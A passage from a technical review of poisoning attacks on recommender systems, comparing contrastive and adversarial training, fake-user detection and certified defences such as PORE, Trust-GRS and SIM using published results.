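where $z'_u$ and $z''_u$ are the user's two embeddings, *s* is their cosine similarity and τ is a setting called the temperature. Items have a matching loss.

Suppose Ana's two embeddings have a similarity of 0.9. Her first embedding has a similarity of 0.6 to the second embedding of another thriller reader and 0.1 to that of a gardener. With τ = 0.2, her loss is 0.22. Lowering the thriller reader's similarity to 0.1 would reduce the loss to 0.04. By Wu and colleagues' gradient formula, training pushes the thriller reader away about ten times as hard as the gardener. With τ = 1, it pushes the thriller reader only about a third harder. At low temperatures, the loss mainly separates users whose embeddings are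 similar.

Contrastive training should resist random noise. If each copy loses a fifth of its links, a given link is present in one copy and absent from the other about a third of the time. The model has to produce similar embeddings either way, so it can't rely heavily on a single accidental click. But if 299 fake users are linked to the same target, each copy still contains about 239 of those links, so the false pattern looks much the same in both.

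Wu and colleagues tested SGL's resistance to noise by adding false interactions equal to 5 to 20 per cent of the training data. SGL lost less accuracy than LightGCN, and on Amazon-Book it was more accurate with 20 per cent added noise than LightGCN was without any. *Symmetric Graph Contrastive Learning against Noisy Views for Recommendation* (2024) reports a similar advantage when false interactions replace genuine ones. Neither test measures whether a particular item gains exposure.

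Without added noise, three-layer SGL also had higher recall@20 than LightGCN, by 5.6 per cent on Yelp2018 and 16.6 per cent on Amazon-Book. Each training pass on Yelp2018 took four times as long with SGL, but SGL needed 18 passes and LightGCN needed 720, which works out at about 18 minutes instead of three hours. SGL relied less on popular items. On Amazon-Book, the most popular 0.83 per cent of items accounted for 39.9 per cent of LightGCN's recall and 29.2 per cent of SGL's. APR, by contrast, shifts recommendations towards popular items.

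### More exposure for promoted items

In *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023) compared LightGCN with four contrastive models built on it. SGL alters the graph, SSL4Rec contrasts items, and SimGCL and XSimGCL add random noise to the embeddings. The researchers ran nine attacks on four datasets, with fake users equal to 1 per cent of the genuine ones. One of the attacks, their own CLeaR, has full access to the victim model and optimises the fake profiles to raise the target items' rank and spread the embeddings out.

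The table shows the targets' top-50 hit ratio, as a percentage, for the simplest attack and for CLeaR. DouBan contains film ratings, and Epinions contains product reviews.

| Dataset | Attack | LightGCN | SSL4Rec | SGL | SimGCL | XSimGCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DouBan | Random | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| DouBan | CLeaR | 0.23 | 1.81 | 1.01 | 1.59 | 1.00 |
| Epinions | Random | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.51 | 1.17 | 1.61 |
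| Epinions | CLeaR | 0.95 | 5.56 | 4.15 | 3.42 | 4.70 |
| MovieLens-1M | Random | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| MovieLens-1M | CLeaR | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The contrastive model was more exposed than LightGCN in all 144 comparisons, which covered nine attacks and four datasets. The increases ranged from about 5 per cent to more than tenfold. On the Yelp dataset, every hit ratio was below 0.03 per cent, so those comparisons involve very few people. Without an attack, the contrastive models almost never recommended the targets on DouBan or Epinions, so the fake users caused the exposure there. Overall recall stayed stable under the random attack.

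In *Trust-GRS*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found even larger differences with 5 per cent fake users. Under the CLeaR attack on MovieLens-1M, the hit ratio was 0.29 per cent for LightGCN and 9.0 per cent for XSimGCL. Their team is separate from Wang's, but it ran the attacks with the software library that Wang and colleagues had released.

*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* reports less consistent results. It draws five target items at random from the whole catalogue and counts hits in the top 20 recommendations. On MovieLens-1M, CLeaR raised the hit ratio from 4.17 to 4.84 per cent for LightGCN, from 1.71 to 1.98 for SGL and from 1.52 to 2.17 for SimGCL. On Gowalla, LightGCN and SGL both gained 0.75 percentage points, while SimGCL gained only 0.28. On Amazon-book, however, SimGCL gained about twice as much as LightGCN.

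One likely reason for the disagreement is that these fake profiles came from a stand-in model without contrastive training, whereas the 2023 version of CLeaR had access to the model it attacked. The choice of targets also matters. When the targets on MovieLens-1M were all popular, CLeaR added 3.8 percentage points for SGL and 2.3 for LightGCN. With unpopular targets, the gains were almost equal, at 0.32 and 0.30. So contrastive training often makes promotion easier, but the 144 out of 144 result probably overstates how general the effect is.

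### Why spreading the embeddings may help an attacker

BPR pulls users' embeddings towards popular items and leaves unpopular items far away. An attacker promoting an unpopular memoir must therefore move its embedding a long way, and the memoir enters Ana's list only if it outranks one of the many popular books close to her. The contrastive loss pushes embeddings apart, which breaks up these clusters of users and popular items. Wang and colleagues argue that this brings unpopular items, including an attacker's targets, close enough to be recommended to more users.

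The evidence includes two-dimensional maps of the embeddings and the embeddings' singular values, which measure how far the embeddings extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. A few directions dominate in LightGCN, while the singular values fall off more gradually in the contrastive models, so their embeddings fill the space more evenly.

They also derive an upper bound on the contrastive loss. With σ′ and σ″ for the singular values of the two copies and *N* for the number of users and items,

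$$L_{\text{con}} < N\max_j \sigma'_j\sigma''_j-\sum_j\sigma'_j\sigma''_j+N\ln N$$

Reducing the largest singular value lowers the bound on the loss, so they conclude that contrastive training evens out the singular values. The bound is too loose to support this conclusion, and the measured singular values are better evidence. If the two copies agree exactly, the loss is at most *N* ln *N* whatever the singular values are, and the bound exceeds this whenever there are more users and items than embedding dimensions.

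A more direct test uses a version of CLeaR that only spreads the embeddings, without trying to raise the targets' rank. This version reached hit ratios of 0.35 to 0.57 per cent on DouBan and 0.94 to 2.45 per cent on Epinions. Any fake users who interact with the targets would raise hit ratios above the near-zero figures for no attack, which Wang and colleagues use for comparison. The spreading version did better than the random attack in five of the eight cases and worse in three. Deliberate spreading seems to help in some models, but the experiment does not show that it explains the whole effect.

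### Random noise and worst-case perturbations

SimGCL and APR both perturb embeddings during training, but for different purposes. APR trains the model to keep a user's items in the right order despite the perturbation. SimGCL's contrastive loss only trains it to match noisy versions of the same user's embedding, which it can do even if the noise reorders that user's recommendations. The loss also pushes different users' embeddings apart, and would do so without any noise.

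This may be why APR reduced attack success in most of the LightGCN tests while contrastive training often increased it. But the methods also affect popularity differently, and most of these attacks promoted unpopular items, so the results don't show whether the kind of perturbation or the shift in popularity matters more. Training a model to match its two copies without pushing different users apart would help separate these explanations. The tests do show that a model can become steadier under random noise while becoming easier to manipulate with fake profiles.

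### Trust-GRS

Mu and colleagues try to keep contrastive training while reducing the influence of suspected fake data. They start from the observation that LightGCN's training loss on DouBan fell faster for fake data than for genuine data under all nine attacks they tried. This is a problem for denoising methods such as ADT, which treat low-loss clicks as reliable.

Deleting the data with the lowest loss was not enough. The lowest 0.5 per cent was entirely fake in their test, but the lowest 5 per cent included 18 per cent genuine data, and heavier deletion reduced recommendation performance by up to 41 per cent. Trust-GRS uses the small, reliable group to find the targets instead:

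1. Train for five passes and select the 0.5 per cent with the lowest loss.
2. Score the items in these profiles with a version of PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages by their links. Items that more of the selected users share score higher. Scale the scores from 0 to 1 and give every other item 0.
3. Treat items above a threshold, normally 0.6, as fake. Score each user by the average of their items' scores.
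4. Train again, giving suspected users and items less weight in LightGCN's averaging.
5. In the contrastive loss, multiply the similarity between two users or items by

$$f=P_1P_2+\beta\,\lvert P_1-P_2\rvert$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the estimated probabilities that the first and second users are genuine. With β = 10, the factor is 1 for two genuine users, 10 for one genuine and one fake user, and 0 for two fake users. The loss therefore pushes suspected fakes away from everyone else.

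Trust-GRS reduced the hit ratio to zero in all 36 tests with LightGCN, which covered 12 attacks on three datasets, and in all 24 tests with contrastive models. On XSimGCL with MovieLens-1M, CLeaR's hit ratio fell from 9.0 to 1.7 per cent with the changed averaging alone and to 0.09 per cent with the changed contrastive loss alone. This is consistent with the original contrastive loss accounting for most of the attack's effect.

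The method depends on fake users sharing targets and being easy to learn. Stronger attacks imitate genuine users more closely. Without the threshold, three of these attacks still reached between 0.12 and 0.22 per cent of users on MovieLens-1M. Lowering the threshold catches more targets but also more genuine items, and it reduced recommendation performance by up to 31 per cent.

Mu and colleagues report little harm on clean data. But the scaling in step 2 always gives the top item a score of 1, so at least one item counts as fake even when nobody has attacked. That item could well be a best-seller, and losing it would barely change average accuracy.

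### Finding targets by their unusual embeddings

In *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on the 2023 study, propose a defence based on singular values called SIM (Spectral Irregularity Mitigation). It assumes that a few main directions describe most genuine items well. A promoted item should fit those directions poorly because it is linked to an unnaturally broad set of users.

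1. After each pass, rebuild every item's embedding from the main directions only and measure the error.
2. Flag items whose error exceeds the average by at least γ standard deviations.
3. During the next pass, penalise the similarity between each flagged item and the users closest to it.

The table compares SIM with other defences on XSimGCL under CLeaR, again as a hit ratio in per cent. BOD and DCF are denoising methods. BOD reweights interactions and DCF corrects their labels.

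| Dataset | No defence | BOD | DCF | GraphRfi | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DouBan | 0.359 | 0.280 | 0.221 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Epinions | 1.640 | 1.619 | 1.583 | 1.479 | 1.440 |
| Gowalla | 0.147 | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0.050 | 0.030 |

The denoisers BOD and DCF weakened the attack in all 36 comparisons across six attacks, by 1 to 39 per cent. Unlike StDenoise, which often helped the attacker, they gave some protection, but only a little.

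Across four contrastive models and the same six attacks, SIM reduced the hit ratio by 70 to 100 per cent on DouBan, 10 to 89 per cent on Gowalla and 3 to 54 per cent on Epinions. *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* describes the reductions on DouBan and Gowalla as at least tenfold, though none of the 24 reductions on Gowalla is that large. The paper attributes the weak results on Epinions to sparse data, where separating an item from its closest users can break rare but genuine links.

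SIM found the targets but also flagged many other items. When the researchers deleted every flagged item, the hit ratio fell to zero on all three datasets, and recall fell by 6 to 12 per cent. On Epinions and Gowalla, protection weakened once γ rose above about 1. If the errors followed a bell curve, a γ of about 1 would flag about 16 per cent of items, or some 5,200 on Gowalla, to catch ten targets. SIM's penalty is gentler than deletion, and recall was slightly higher with SIM than without it.

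The tests of SIM do not include the simplest remedy, dropping the contrastive loss. In the 2023 experiments on Epinions, LightGCN's hit ratio under CLeaR was about a fifth of XSimGCL's. On similar data, an operator might get more protection from plain LightGCN than from XSimGCL with SIM, but with less accurate recommendations.

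## What can be proved

A proof can cover every possible fake profile, while experiments cover only the attacks that somebody ran. But proofs often hold only for a recommender much simpler than a real one, as those for PamaCF and APT do. The proof for a third method, PORE, applies to real recommenders but does not cover the promotion of a target item.

### A recommender with one item

The theory behind PamaCF concerns a system with a single item, which each user either likes (a rating *r* of 1) or dislikes (−1). Zhang and colleagues draw the users' starting embeddings from bell curves, so that people who like the item cluster around a point $\bar u$ and people who dislike it cluster around $-\bar u$. The item starts at the average of the users' embeddings, with the signs reversed for those who dislike it:

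$$u\sim\mathcal{N}(r\bar u,\sigma^2 I),\qquad v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i u_i$$

Here *n* is the number of users and σ is the spread of each cluster. The system predicts that a user likes the item if the dot product of *u* and *v* is positive. Training lowers the loss $-\sum r\,(u\cdot v)$. With η for the learning rate (the step size, called α in earlier formulas), an ordinary pass changes a user's embedding to

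$$u \leftarrow u+\eta\, r\, v$$

Adversarial training adds the same loss under a worst-case perturbation, with weight λ. The perturbation moves the item away from users who like it and towards users who dislike it, and the step becomes

$$u \leftarrow \Big(1-\frac{\eta\lambda\epsilon}{\lVert u\rVert}\Big)u+\eta(1+\lambda)\, r\, v$$

This shrinks the old embedding slightly and takes a step towards the correct answer that is 1 + λ times as long.

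Theorem 1 compares two copies of a model after the same number of ordinary passes. One copy then makes another ordinary pass and the other makes an adversarial one. Zhang and colleagues prove that the second copy is less likely to get a user's rating wrong, where the probability is over the random starting position of the item. Theorem 2 extends the result to data that include fake users. Both theorems require $\lVert\bar u\rVert$ to be much larger than σ, and

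$$\epsilon<\frac{\min(\lVert u\rVert,\lVert\bar u\rVert)}{\eta\lambda}$$

This condition is very loose. With η = 0.01, λ = 1 and vectors of length 1, it allows any ε below 100, although He and colleagues found that budgets above 1 ruined training with APR. Zhang and colleagues also derive a limit for models with many items. It equals the limit above divided by the total slope of the loss over the user's interactions. For a user with 25 interactions and BPR's largest possible slope, the limit would be 4, still eight times the usual budget. They acknowledge that other factors matter in real training and conclude only that the limit rises with the length of the user's embedding.

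### A larger learning rate gives almost the same gain

The proof works by asking how wrong a prediction can be before one pass fails to correct it. An adversarial pass can correct an error (1 + λ)γ times as large as an ordinary pass can, where

$$\gamma=\Big(1-\frac{\eta\lambda\epsilon}{\lVert u\rVert}\Big)^{-1}$$

With η = 0.01, λ = 1, ε = 0.5 and an embedding of length 1, γ is about 1.005 and the whole factor is 2.01. The perturbation affects only γ. The factor 1 + λ comes from counting the loss twice and is present even when ε = 0.

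Suppose a user likes the item, but after training her embedding is (−0.015, 1) and the item's is (1, 0). Her score is −0.015, so the prediction is wrong. Training in this model lengthens the item's embedding without changing its direction, so we can ignore the item's update when we check the sign of the score.

| Next pass | User's new score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, η = 0.01 | −0.0050 | Wrong |
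| Adversarial, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.5 | 0.0051 | Right |
| Ordinary, η = 0.02 | 0.0050 | Right |

An ordinary pass with a learning rate of about 0.0201 would give this user the same prediction as the adversarial pass. Zhang and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it follows from their update formulas. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't separate the benefit of adversarial perturbations from the benefit of larger steps.

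Comparing the models after the same number of passes also favours adversarial training, because an adversarial pass takes nearly twice as long as an ordinary one. In a system with 100 users and η = 0.01, the item's embedding grows by at least a tenth in every ordinary pass. Two ordinary passes could then correct an error at least 2.1 times as large as one ordinary pass could, while a single adversarial pass could correct one 2.01 times as large.

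This does not show that APR's measured gains came from larger steps. Zhang and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method, although only among values ten times apart, and He and colleagues found that 1,000 more passes of BPR barely helped, while APR did help. The theorem therefore does not explain the gains in those experiments.

Such an explanation is hard to find in the simplified one-item model for two reasons. First, the theorem measures error on a rating the model has just trained on, whereas the experiments measured accuracy on hidden interactions. Fitting known ratings faster does not necessarily improve predictions of new ones. Second, the loss has the same slope for every user, however good the prediction already is, so the model leaves out the way perturbations enlarge BPR's training steps.

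### Bounds on the improvement

Theorem 3 gives limits on how much a user's error can fall in one adversarial pass. With *d* for the number of dimensions, Φ(*x*) for the share of a standard bell curve below *x*, and $A=\lVert\bar u\rVert^2+d\sigma^2/(n-1)$, the reduction lies between

$$\Phi\Big(\tfrac{\sqrt{n-1}}{\sigma}\big(\lVert\bar u\rVert+\eta A\Psi\big)\Big)-\Phi\Big(\tfrac{\sqrt{n-1}}{\sigma}\lVert\bar u\rVert\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad 2\,\Phi\Big(\tfrac{\sqrt{n-1}}{2\sigma}\,\eta A\Psi\Big)-1$$

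where

$$\Psi=(1+\lambda)\,\gamma\,\frac{C}{\lVert u\rVert}$$

and *C* is the factor by which training has stretched the item's embedding so far.

The lower limit guarantees almost no reduction in error. With 101 users, $\lVert\bar u\rVert$ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the two values of Φ are both so close to 1 that they differ by less than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. This limit describes a user whose embedding already points in the ideal direction, so there is hardly any error left to remove.

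The upper limit better indicates where the gain comes from. With the same values, 64 dimensions, and *C* and $\lVert u\rVert$ both equal to 1, an ordinary pass could lower the error by at most 38.5 percentage points. Doubling the learning rate raises that limit to 68.6 points, and an adversarial pass with ε = 0.5 raises it to 68.8.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a larger perturbation, within the permitted range, improves both limits, and PamaCF gives users with long embeddings larger budgets on that basis. But their conclusion assumes that *C* is fixed, whereas by their own formulas it depends on ε after the first adversarial pass. In the example with 101 users, one ordinary pass followed by one adversarial pass stretches the item's embedding to about 4.05 times its original length if ε = 0, but only 3.55 times if ε = 0.5. In the next pass, *C* is therefore 12 per cent smaller, while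 γ is only 0.5 per cent larger, so the perturbation makes both limits worse. This argument therefore does not explain PamaCF's good results with fake users, though those results do not depend on it.

### What the theorem covers when there are fake users

In the poisoned version of the model, the attacker adds fake user embeddings directly, and the item's embedding starts at the average of the genuine and fake ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that, with only one item, adding embeddings directly is equivalent to choosing the fake users' interactions in a larger catalogue. They cap the size of each entry in a fake embedding, but their theorem doesn't limit the number of fake users.

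The theorem only compares the errors of the two training methods. If fake users completely reversed the item's embedding, most predictions would be wrong with either method, and the theorem would still hold as long as adversarial training got slightly fewer of them wrong. In this model, adversarial training compensates by moving the users' embeddings further, as a larger learning rate would, rather than by restoring the item's embedding.

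The theorem also has little bearing on promotion. Its model has a single item, so there is no list of recommendations and no competitor for a target to overtake. Every genuine user in the model has rated the item, and training uses that rating to correct the prediction. Ana has no record of the memoir, so nothing in the data directly corrects her score for it, and T-HR counts only users who, like her, have no record of the target.

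### APT's upper bound

The theory behind APT makes simplifying assumptions similar to those of Zhang and colleagues, who took their loss and much of their one-item framework from the APT paper. In that paper, Wu and colleagues prove that adding their helpful invented users can raise the upper bound on robustness to poisoning. They also give what they describe as the first proof that adversarial training makes recommenders more robust.

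An upper bound limits how robust a model can be. Suppose a model could withstand at most 20 fake users, and APT raises this limit to 40. The model might still fail with 10 fake users, just as it might have before. Raising the limit matters if the limit was what constrained the model's robustness, but an operator who wants a guarantee needs a lower bound, which is a number of fake users that the model will certainly withstand.

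Xu and colleagues, two of whom had worked on APT, later wrote that adversarial training was designed mainly for evasion attacks, which alter the input to a finished model. They described it as a weak defence against poisoning. This is compatible with the earlier proof, because a positive effect can be small.

### PORE: outvoting the fake users

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a lower bound. It builds many recommenders, each from a small random group of users, and lets them vote. If there are few fake users, many groups will contain none, so the attacker cannot influence those groups' votes.

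1. Draw *s* users at random and train an ordinary recommender on their records alone. Any algorithm will do.
2. Let this model recommend one item to each of the *s* users.
3. Repeat many times. The main experiments used 100,000 models.
4. Recommend to each user the ten items that received the most votes.

To find out how many recommendations are safe, Jia and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the attacker chooses the vote of every group that contains a fake user. Suppose Ana is one of the 943 users in MovieLens-100K and each group has 200 users. She then belongs to about 21,200 of the 100,000 groups. Say her five favourite films get 6,000, 5,000, 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 votes, and a dozen other films get about 100 each.

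If an attacker adds one fake user, about 79 per cent of Ana's groups still contain only genuine users, so her fifth film keeps at least 1,576 votes and the other films start with about 79 each. Pushing the fifth film out of her top ten would require six other films to overtake it, which would take nearly 9,000 votes, but the attacker controls only about 4,470. All five films therefore stay in her top ten, whatever the fake user rates.

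| Fake users | Ana's groups with no fake user (%) | Favourites certain to stay in her top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.9 | 5 |
| 2 | 62.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 49.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 38.8 | 2 |
| 5 | 30.7 | 1 |
| 6 | 24.2 | 0 |

The general condition follows the same reasoning. Let $p_r$ be the share of all models that vote for the *r*-th most popular film in the set we want to protect, and $P_c$ the total share for *c* competing films. For *n* genuine users, *e* fake ones and lists of ten, at least *r* of the protected films stay if, for some *c* between 1 and 11 − *r*,

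$$p_r>\frac{P_c+\delta}{c},\qquad \delta=\frac{s}{n+e}\cdot\frac{\binom{n+e}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}}-\frac{s}{n}$$

The competitors are the 11 − *r* most popular films outside the protected set, and $P_c$ is the combined popularity of the *c* least popular of these. The quantity δ measures the votes the attacker controls, scaled to match the shares before the attack. Dividing by *c* accounts for the attacker having to spread those votes over several films.

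This division is the main advance over an older guarantee for classifiers, which considers each competitor separately. In Ana's case, the older method would allow a single competitor to receive all 4,470 votes, so it would protect only her top film against one fake user. Jia and colleagues found that on MovieLens-10M, the older guarantee fell to zero with one fake user, while PORE's did not.

PORE can't train on every possible group, so it estimates the vote shares from a sample and allows for sampling error. With the usual settings, the chance that the guarantee is wrong for even one user is at most 0.1 per cent. The protected set can be the items recommended before the attack or a user's hidden test items. In the second case, the number of safe items gives the minimum accuracy under any attack within the limit.

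### How far the guarantee reaches

The formula limits the number of fake users against which PORE can guarantee its recommendations. The limit is highest when every model that includes a user votes for the same film. In that case, with the usual settings on MovieLens-100K, it is 10 fake users, or about 1 per cent of the genuine ones. On MovieLens-1M, with groups of 500 out of 6,040 users, it is 27, or less than half a per cent. For most people the votes are more divided, so the limit is lower. The experiments with TCD used 28 fake users on MovieLens-100K and 181 on MovieLens-1M, far more than PORE could certify.

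Smaller groups raise the ceiling because fewer of them contain a fake user. On MovieLens-100K, groups of 100 would raise it to 21 and groups of 300 would lower it to 6. But smaller groups give each model less to learn from. Jia and colleagues found that larger groups gave stronger guarantees when there were very few fake users.

PORE reduced accuracy only slightly. The table compares it with a single model trained on all users, when there is no attack. Precision@10 is the share of the ten recommended films that are among the user's hidden films. The item-based algorithm predicts ratings from similarities between items.

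| Dataset | Algorithm | Precision@10, single model | Precision@10, PORE | Recall@10, single model | Recall@10, PORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | Item-based | 0.331 | 0.333 | 0.176 | 0.178 |
| MovieLens-100K | BPR | 0.350 | 0.352 | 0.182 | 0.173 |
| MovieLens-1M | Item-based | 0.270 | 0.263 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| MovieLens-1M | BPR | 0.324 | 0.363 | 0.118 | 0.119 |

The largest loss is about 5 per cent, in recall with BPR on MovieLens-100K, while precision with BPR on MovieLens-1M rose by 12 per cent. These results come from groups of 300 and 1,000 users, larger than the groups used for most of the guarantees, though Jia and colleagues report similar accuracy with other sizes. The greater drawback is the amount of computation required. A few models are enough for good recommendations, but a strong guarantee requires many, because the estimates of the vote shares must be precise.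 On MovieLens-10M, the researchers reduced the number of models from 100,000 to 1,000 to keep training manageable.

PORE also needs clean data to start from. If an operator's records already contain fake users, the operator can learn how many more it would take to change the current recommendations, but those recommendations may already favour somebody's product.

The most important restriction is that PORE covers only untargeted attacks, which try to make recommendations worse overall. If five of Ana's ten places are safe, an attacker can still try to put the memoir in one of the other five. Only a guarantee for all ten places would keep it out, but under the usual settings the formula can protect at most eight, even against a single fake user. Jia and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work, where a guarantee would be an upper limit on the number of genuine users who receive the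 target. T-HR measures how many receive it under one particular attack.

The threat model may be stricter than necessary, because it lets every fake user rate all 1,682 films in MovieLens-100K, which would be easy to notice. Limiting the length of fake profiles, or using the details of one algorithm in the proof, might give stronger guarantees.

Other certificates address related problems. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) deals with nodes that an attacker injects into a graph, such as fake accounts in the graph that LightGCN uses. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* considers an attacker who interferes while a model keeps learning, as many live recommenders do, but its demonstration is estimating the average of a stream of numbers, a much simpler task than recommendation.

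### From embeddings to fake users

A guarantee about embeddings is much easier to obtain, at least for MF. In the first example of a fake account, Ana's embedding was (2, 1), and the cookbook scored 1.0 for her and the memoir 0.7. Her embedding has length 2.24, so moving a book's embedding by a distance *x* changes its score by at most 2.24*x*. If neither book's embedding moves by more than 0.067, the memoir cannot score higher than the cookbook. This holds for every direction, so there is no need to search for the worst one.

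The guarantee would not have helped Ana, because the fake account moved each book's embedding by about 0.13. To get a guarantee about fake users, we would need a limit on how far a given number of accounts can move an embedding during training. That distance depends on the learning rate, the number of passes, the rest of the data and the contents of the fake profiles. The theorems behind PamaCF do not provide such a limit, because they assume the attacker adds embeddings directly. PORE does not need one, because it counts every vote from a model trained on a fake user as the attacker's and relies only on the models trained without fake users.

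## Tests by attackers who know the defence

Without a proof that covers promotion, an operator has to rely on experiments, and most of those so far used fake profiles that followed a fixed rule or that the attacker had optimised on an undefended model. Such a test can make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose an attacker can choose between three sets of fake profiles:

| Fake profiles | Users reached, no defence | Users reached, with defence |
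|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 |
| B | 80 | 60 |
| C | 40 | 30 |

An attacker who optimises on the undefended model chooses A, and the experimenters report that the defence stopped 95 per cent of the attack. An attacker who knows about the defence chooses B and still reaches 60 people. Write $S(D,a)$ for the success of attack *a* against defence *D*, and $a_0$ for the attack that works best with no defence. Then

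$$S(D,a_0)\ \le\ \max_a S(D,a)$$

The usual test measures the damage from standard attacks, but an operator needs to know the most damage that any attack of the same size could do. Testers can estimate this with an adaptive attack, which they optimise against the defended model. The estimate can still be too low, because nobody can search every possible profile. A good adaptive attack should do at least as much damage as any standard attack of the same size, since the attacker could always reuse the standard attack's profiles.

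### VAT and the adaptive DP attack

Zhang and colleagues tested VAT, their method that adjusts the size of perturbations to each user, against an adaptive version of the DP attack. They do not name the dataset, but the results for undefended MF are identical to those for Gowalla. The table gives T-HR@50 in per cent.

| Model | Ordinary DP attack | Adaptive DP attack |
|---|---|---|
| MF, no defence | 0.201 | 0.201 |
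| Best competing defence | 0.034 | 0.049 |
| VAT | 0.028 | 0.033 |

Against VAT, the adaptive attack reached about 10 users per target, compared with 8 for the ordinary attack. Recommendation quality stayed high, with an HR@20 of 13.46 per cent.

VAT's lead over the best competitor grew from 17 per cent under the ordinary attack to 33 per cent under the adaptive one. The adaptive attack was slightly more successful against VAT than the ordinary one, though variation between runs could explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that VAT performs better against the adaptive attack is therefore true only of its lead.

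The adaptive attack also fails the simple check. In the ordinary tests on Gowalla, the random attack, which picks its filler items arbitrarily, reached about 36 users per target despite VAT, more than three times as many as the adaptive DP attack. An attack close to VAT's worst case would have done at least as well as the random one. Either the adaptive attack was poorly optimised, or the DP approach works badly against this kind of defence. APR's results suggest the second explanation, since APR also removed most of the ordinary DP attack's effect on this model but did not weaken the random attack.

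The test covers one model and one attack. Zhang and colleagues did not adapt the Rev attack, which they say depends too closely on the loss function. Yet the unadapted Rev attack reached about 31 users per target with VAT, so a stronger version would have been a harder test.

### Attacks trained together with Triple Cooperative Defense

Wang and colleagues tested Triple Cooperative Defense (TCD), which trains each of three models on predictions the other two agree on, against two attacks they designed. CoAttack optimises all the fake profiles together on an undefended model, whereas the DP attack adds them one at a time. GCoAttack also optimises the profiles together, but does so while TCD is running, as a game between attacker and defender.

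The table gives the targets' top-50 hit ratio in per cent. As in the earlier TCD tests, the attacker saw 40 per cent of the data and added 3 per cent fake users.

| Dataset | Targets | No attack | GCoAttack, no defence | DP, with TCD | CoAttack, with TCD | GCoAttack, with TCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | Unpopular | 0.0 | 72.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| FilmTrust | Random | 20.7 | 85.8 | 18.1 | 16.9 | 17.2 |
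| MovieLens-100K | Unpopular | 0.0 | 98.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| MovieLens-100K | Random | 5.4 | 50.1 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 10.3 |
| MovieLens-1M | Unpopular | 0.0 | 99.8 | 14.4 | 80.5 | 86.4 |
| MovieLens-1M | Random | 0.0 | 30.0 | 8.4 | 35.9 | 36.6 |

(For the last row, the paper's comparison of defences lists 26.6 per cent without a defence. That figure matches an attacker who saw only 20 per cent of the data.)

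TCD remained effective on the two smaller datasets but largely failed on MovieLens-1M, where the attack with random targets was more successful with TCD than without it. This failure could not be detected from recommendation accuracy. With unpopular targets, TCD's HR@50 under GCoAttack was 12.0 per cent, higher than the 10.4 per cent that ordinary training achieved on clean data. Wang and colleagues report that TCD reduces the impact of attacks by more than 82 per cent on average for unpopular targets, but this average obscures the failure on MovieLens-1M.

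Knowing the defence helped the attacker in all six rows, but only a little. With unpopular targets on MovieLens-1M, most of the increase in attack success came from switching from the DP attack to CoAttack, neither of which took TCD into account. The earlier tests therefore overstated TCD's strength mainly because the attacks were weak. Training against TCD also made the attack stronger when there was no defence, with GCoAttack beating CoAttack in all 30 comparisons across three datasets, two kinds of target and five levels of attacker knowledge.

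TCD may have done worse on MovieLens-1M because it used only a fifth of its pseudo-labels there. Repeating the GCoAttack test with all of them would show whether that was the reason.

Adversarial training on the embeddings offered almost no protection from GCoAttack. For unpopular target items, the hit ratio stayed at 99.7 per cent on MovieLens-1M and rose from 72.6 to 80.5 per cent on FilmTrust. However, the perturbations used in training were very small, as in the earlier TCD tests.

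### GraphRfi and its repair

GraphRfi, which gives suspected fake users less weight in training, weakened most of the attacks in the shared fake-user experiment, but none of those attacks was designed to target it. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022) designed MetaC to target GraphRfi in *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*. They assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows all the data and the algorithm and is limited only in the number of fake accounts and the ratings per account (15). MetaC promoted its targets against GraphRfi more successfully than the older attacks did, both on reviews of Chicago restaurants and hotels (YelpCHI) and on Amazon film and television reviews (Movies).

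GraphRfi is vulnerable because it learns from labels, which can be wrong. In these tests the operator had correctly labelled 30 per cent of the injected fake users and had labelled the rest as genuine. As training went on, the detector learned these wrong labels, and the suspicion scores of the mislabelled users fell close to those of genuine users.

Suppose GraphRfi ends up giving 30 labelled fake users a weight of 0.1 and 70 unlabelled ones a weight of 0.9. Together, these 100 fake users influence training as much as 66 ordinary users would. Deleting the 30 known fakes does not necessarily help, because the detector then loses its examples of fraud. In some tests, deletion left the targets more exposed than GraphRfi alone did.

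Lai and colleagues' repair, the Posterior-Detection Recommender (PDR), treats the labels as uncertain:

1. Give each user a starting probability of being fake. In the experiments this was 20 per cent for users labelled genuine and 99 per cent for users labelled fake.
2. Train a detector to estimate the probability from the user's ratings as well as the starting value, and use the result to weight the user's training loss.
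3. Where the detector is confident, move the starting value a little towards its estimate. For a user who starts at 0.20 and whom the detector puts at 0.90, the new value is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.235.

PDR treats its detector as confident when the output is above one threshold or below another. Both thresholds are meant to tighten during training, but the printed rule for updating them appears to swap the minimum and the maximum. As written, it would stop all upward corrections after the first, so anyone reimplementing PDR should check this step.

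PDR also works with matrix factorization (MF). The table gives the targets' top-10 hit ratio in per cent without a defence, with a detector that treats the labels as correct, and with PDR, in that order. With no attack and no defence, MF had a hit ratio of 21.4 per cent on YelpCHI and 18.3 per cent on Movies.

| Dataset | Fake users (%) | DP attack | MetaC |
|---|---|---|---|
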